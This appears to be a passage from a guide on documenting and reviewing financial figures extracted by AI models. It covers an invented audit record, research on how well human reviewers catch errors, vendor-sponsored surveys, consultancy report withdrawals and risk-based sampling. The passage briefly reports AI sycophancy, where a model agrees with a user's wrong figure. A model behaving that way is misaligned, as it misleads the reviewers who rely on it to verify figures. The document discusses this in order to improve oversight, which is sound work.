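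The PCAOB's standard for audit documentation is a useful guide to how much to write. The documentation should let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work understand what was done, by whom, when and with what result. This invented record applies that standard to an analysis of the growth of Apple's research spending.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Apple Inc., Form 10-K for the year ended 27 September 2025 |
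| Source cells | Income statement, row "Research and development": 34,550 (2025) and 31,370 (2024) |
| Binding | Apple Inc., consolidated; research and development expense; fiscal 2025 and 2024; US dollars in millions |
| Formula | 34,550 ÷ 31,370 − 1 |
| Result | 0.10137 before rounding; 10.1% as published |
| System | Model name and version, instructions, converter version, date and time of the run |
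| Automatic checks | Both inputs match the tagged facts; the result agrees with the 10% that Apple reports |
| Reviewer | Name, date, and "opened the filing and compared both cells, headings and units" |
| Decision | Accepted without changes |

Recording the model version matters because vendors update their models often. If the department finds in March that a version it used in January misread bracketed numbers, it can search the records for every figure that version produced. Without the version field, it would have to recheck the whole quarter.

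Software can fill in everything except the reviewer's entry and the decision. FinVerify, for instance, stores which checks it applied, the evidence behind each and any failures. The reviewer should describe an action, as in the example, because "reviewed" could mean anything from a glance to a full recalculation. The department should also keep the original answer when a reviewer corrects a figure. Those corrections show which errors the system makes, and a reviewer who never corrects anything may no longer be reading the answers.

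### Whether people catch the errors

There are few experiments in which accountants review a model's figures from financial tables, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks. In *FinED-Bench*, human reviewers found only 44% of the planted errors that required reasoning across a financial document to detect, although most of the errors they reported were real.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), students working alone found an average of 63% of planted errors, and groups of three found 83%. If each member of a group had missed errors independently, the groups would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). They probably fell short because people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so adding reviewers helps less than this calculation suggests. The reviewers were students, though, and the errors did not come from an AI model.

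A model's answer can also make its reader less accurate. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, designed so that GPT-4 was likely to reach the wrong conclusion. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4. Current models would probably solve it, so the percentages are out of date. But a model that is wrong and sounds convincing can still mislead reviewers, and this risk may grow as errors become rarer and reviewers stop expecting them.

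Research on accounting and audit questions was by far the most common use of AI among the audience at one AICPA conference. The AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) cautions against relying too much on AI for such research, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A reviewer who asks the model "This is the 2025 figure, isn't it?" has not verified it, because the model may agree even if the figure is wrong.

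Two changes to the review process could reduce over-reliance. For the most important figures, a second person can look up the answer in the filing without seeing the model's answer, then compare the two. A department can also add a few figures it knows to be wrong to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, provided that it removes them before anyone uses the document. This measures the detection rate of the department's own staff, so the department doesn't have to rely on a rate measured in students in the 1990s.

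### The executive survey

In a 2026 survey presented by Workiva, which sells reporting software, 26% of 847 top executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Workiva's press release of 11 August, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), says the full survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including these executives, in North America, Latin America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

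This result is weaker than it may sound, because the press release does not separate board members from outsiders. It also does not limit the errors to financial figures, define their severity or give a period, so a typing mistake in a board paper and a wrong profit in an annual report would count equally. The result cannot serve as an error rate either, because a company with one error in a million figures would give the same answer as a company with thousands of errors. On the other hand, the survey counts only errors that an internal audit found, so companies that never looked would report none.

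Workiva has a commercial interest in the result. Its platform connects figures to their sources, and the press release quotes a customer who calls generic AI insufficient for financial reporting and recommends specialised AI built on auditable data. This is a reason to be cautious about the questions and the emphasis, though it does not make the answers false.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reports that 45% of the executives surveyed were very confident and 39% somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, even without human review. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports a slightly lower total, 76%, among the people who did the work. It also reports that 47% of the institutional investors in the survey actively look for AI errors in company disclosures.

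Other surveys report similar results, but their sponsors have similar interests. Accounting Today cites a survey by Parseur, which sells data-extraction software, in which 88% of American business leaders were confident in the data feeding their systems, while 69% at least sometimes found errors in data taken from documents. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor Macabacus, in which more than six in ten finance professionals believed that flawed AI content had reached a client. Their belief is weaker evidence than errors detected by an audit would be.

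### The consultancies' reports

Several large consultancies have had to withdraw or correct reports because of AI errors. KPMG removed *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI* in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said its descriptions of their AI use were wrong. GPTZero, which sells AI detection, identified the errors and attributed them to hallucination (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment.

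These cases mainly concerned citations and claims about organisations, not figures from tables. They are evidence that review at a large firm can fail, but not of how often it misses a wrong number. Wrong numbers may well be underrepresented among the known cases because they are harder to expose. UBS can recognise a false description of itself, and anyone can search for a book that does not exist, but nobody is similarly placed to notice a real figure taken from the neighbouring column.

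### Full review or risk-based sampling

Checking every figure is safest in principle but takes a lot of time, and the model saves no time if review takes as long as finding the figures by hand. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a survey by the software vendor Datarails, which found that finance teams were spending a growing share of their time fact-checking AI and that most finance chiefs did not trust AI to produce material ready for the board.

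The invented company from the discussion of in-house tests illustrates the choice. Of every 1,000 figures it uses, 700 are copied from main statements and contain 7 errors, 200 are ratios or growth rates and contain 8, and 100 are group totals and contain 30. Assume its reviewers are as good at finding errors as Panko's students.

| Review | Individual checks | Errors caught, of 45 | Errors left |
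|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person checks all 1,000 figures | 1,000 | 28 | 17 |
| One person checks the ratios and group totals | 300 | 24 | 21 |
| Three people check the ratios and group totals | 900 | 32 | 13 |

Checking the 700 copied figures catches only about four more errors, and three people concentrating on the risky figures leave fewer errors than one person checking everything. (Group discussion would take some extra time.)

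But this comparison gives every error the same weight, and the seven errors in copied figures could include revenue or net income, where a mistake does the most damage. A company should sort figures by consequence as well as by error rate. Every figure a model produces for a filing, a valuation or advice to a client should have a named reviewer who checks it against the source, because the company or adviser is responsible for it. For internal screening, where an analyst will look at the filing again before acting, reviewing the risky types of figure is usually enough.

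Reviewers should still check a small random sample of the remaining figures. The sample will catch few of the errors, but it can show that the error rate has risen, for instance after a model update. When reviewers find an error, they should identify its cause and use the records to trace every other figure from the same table, converter or model version, because those figures may also be wrong.
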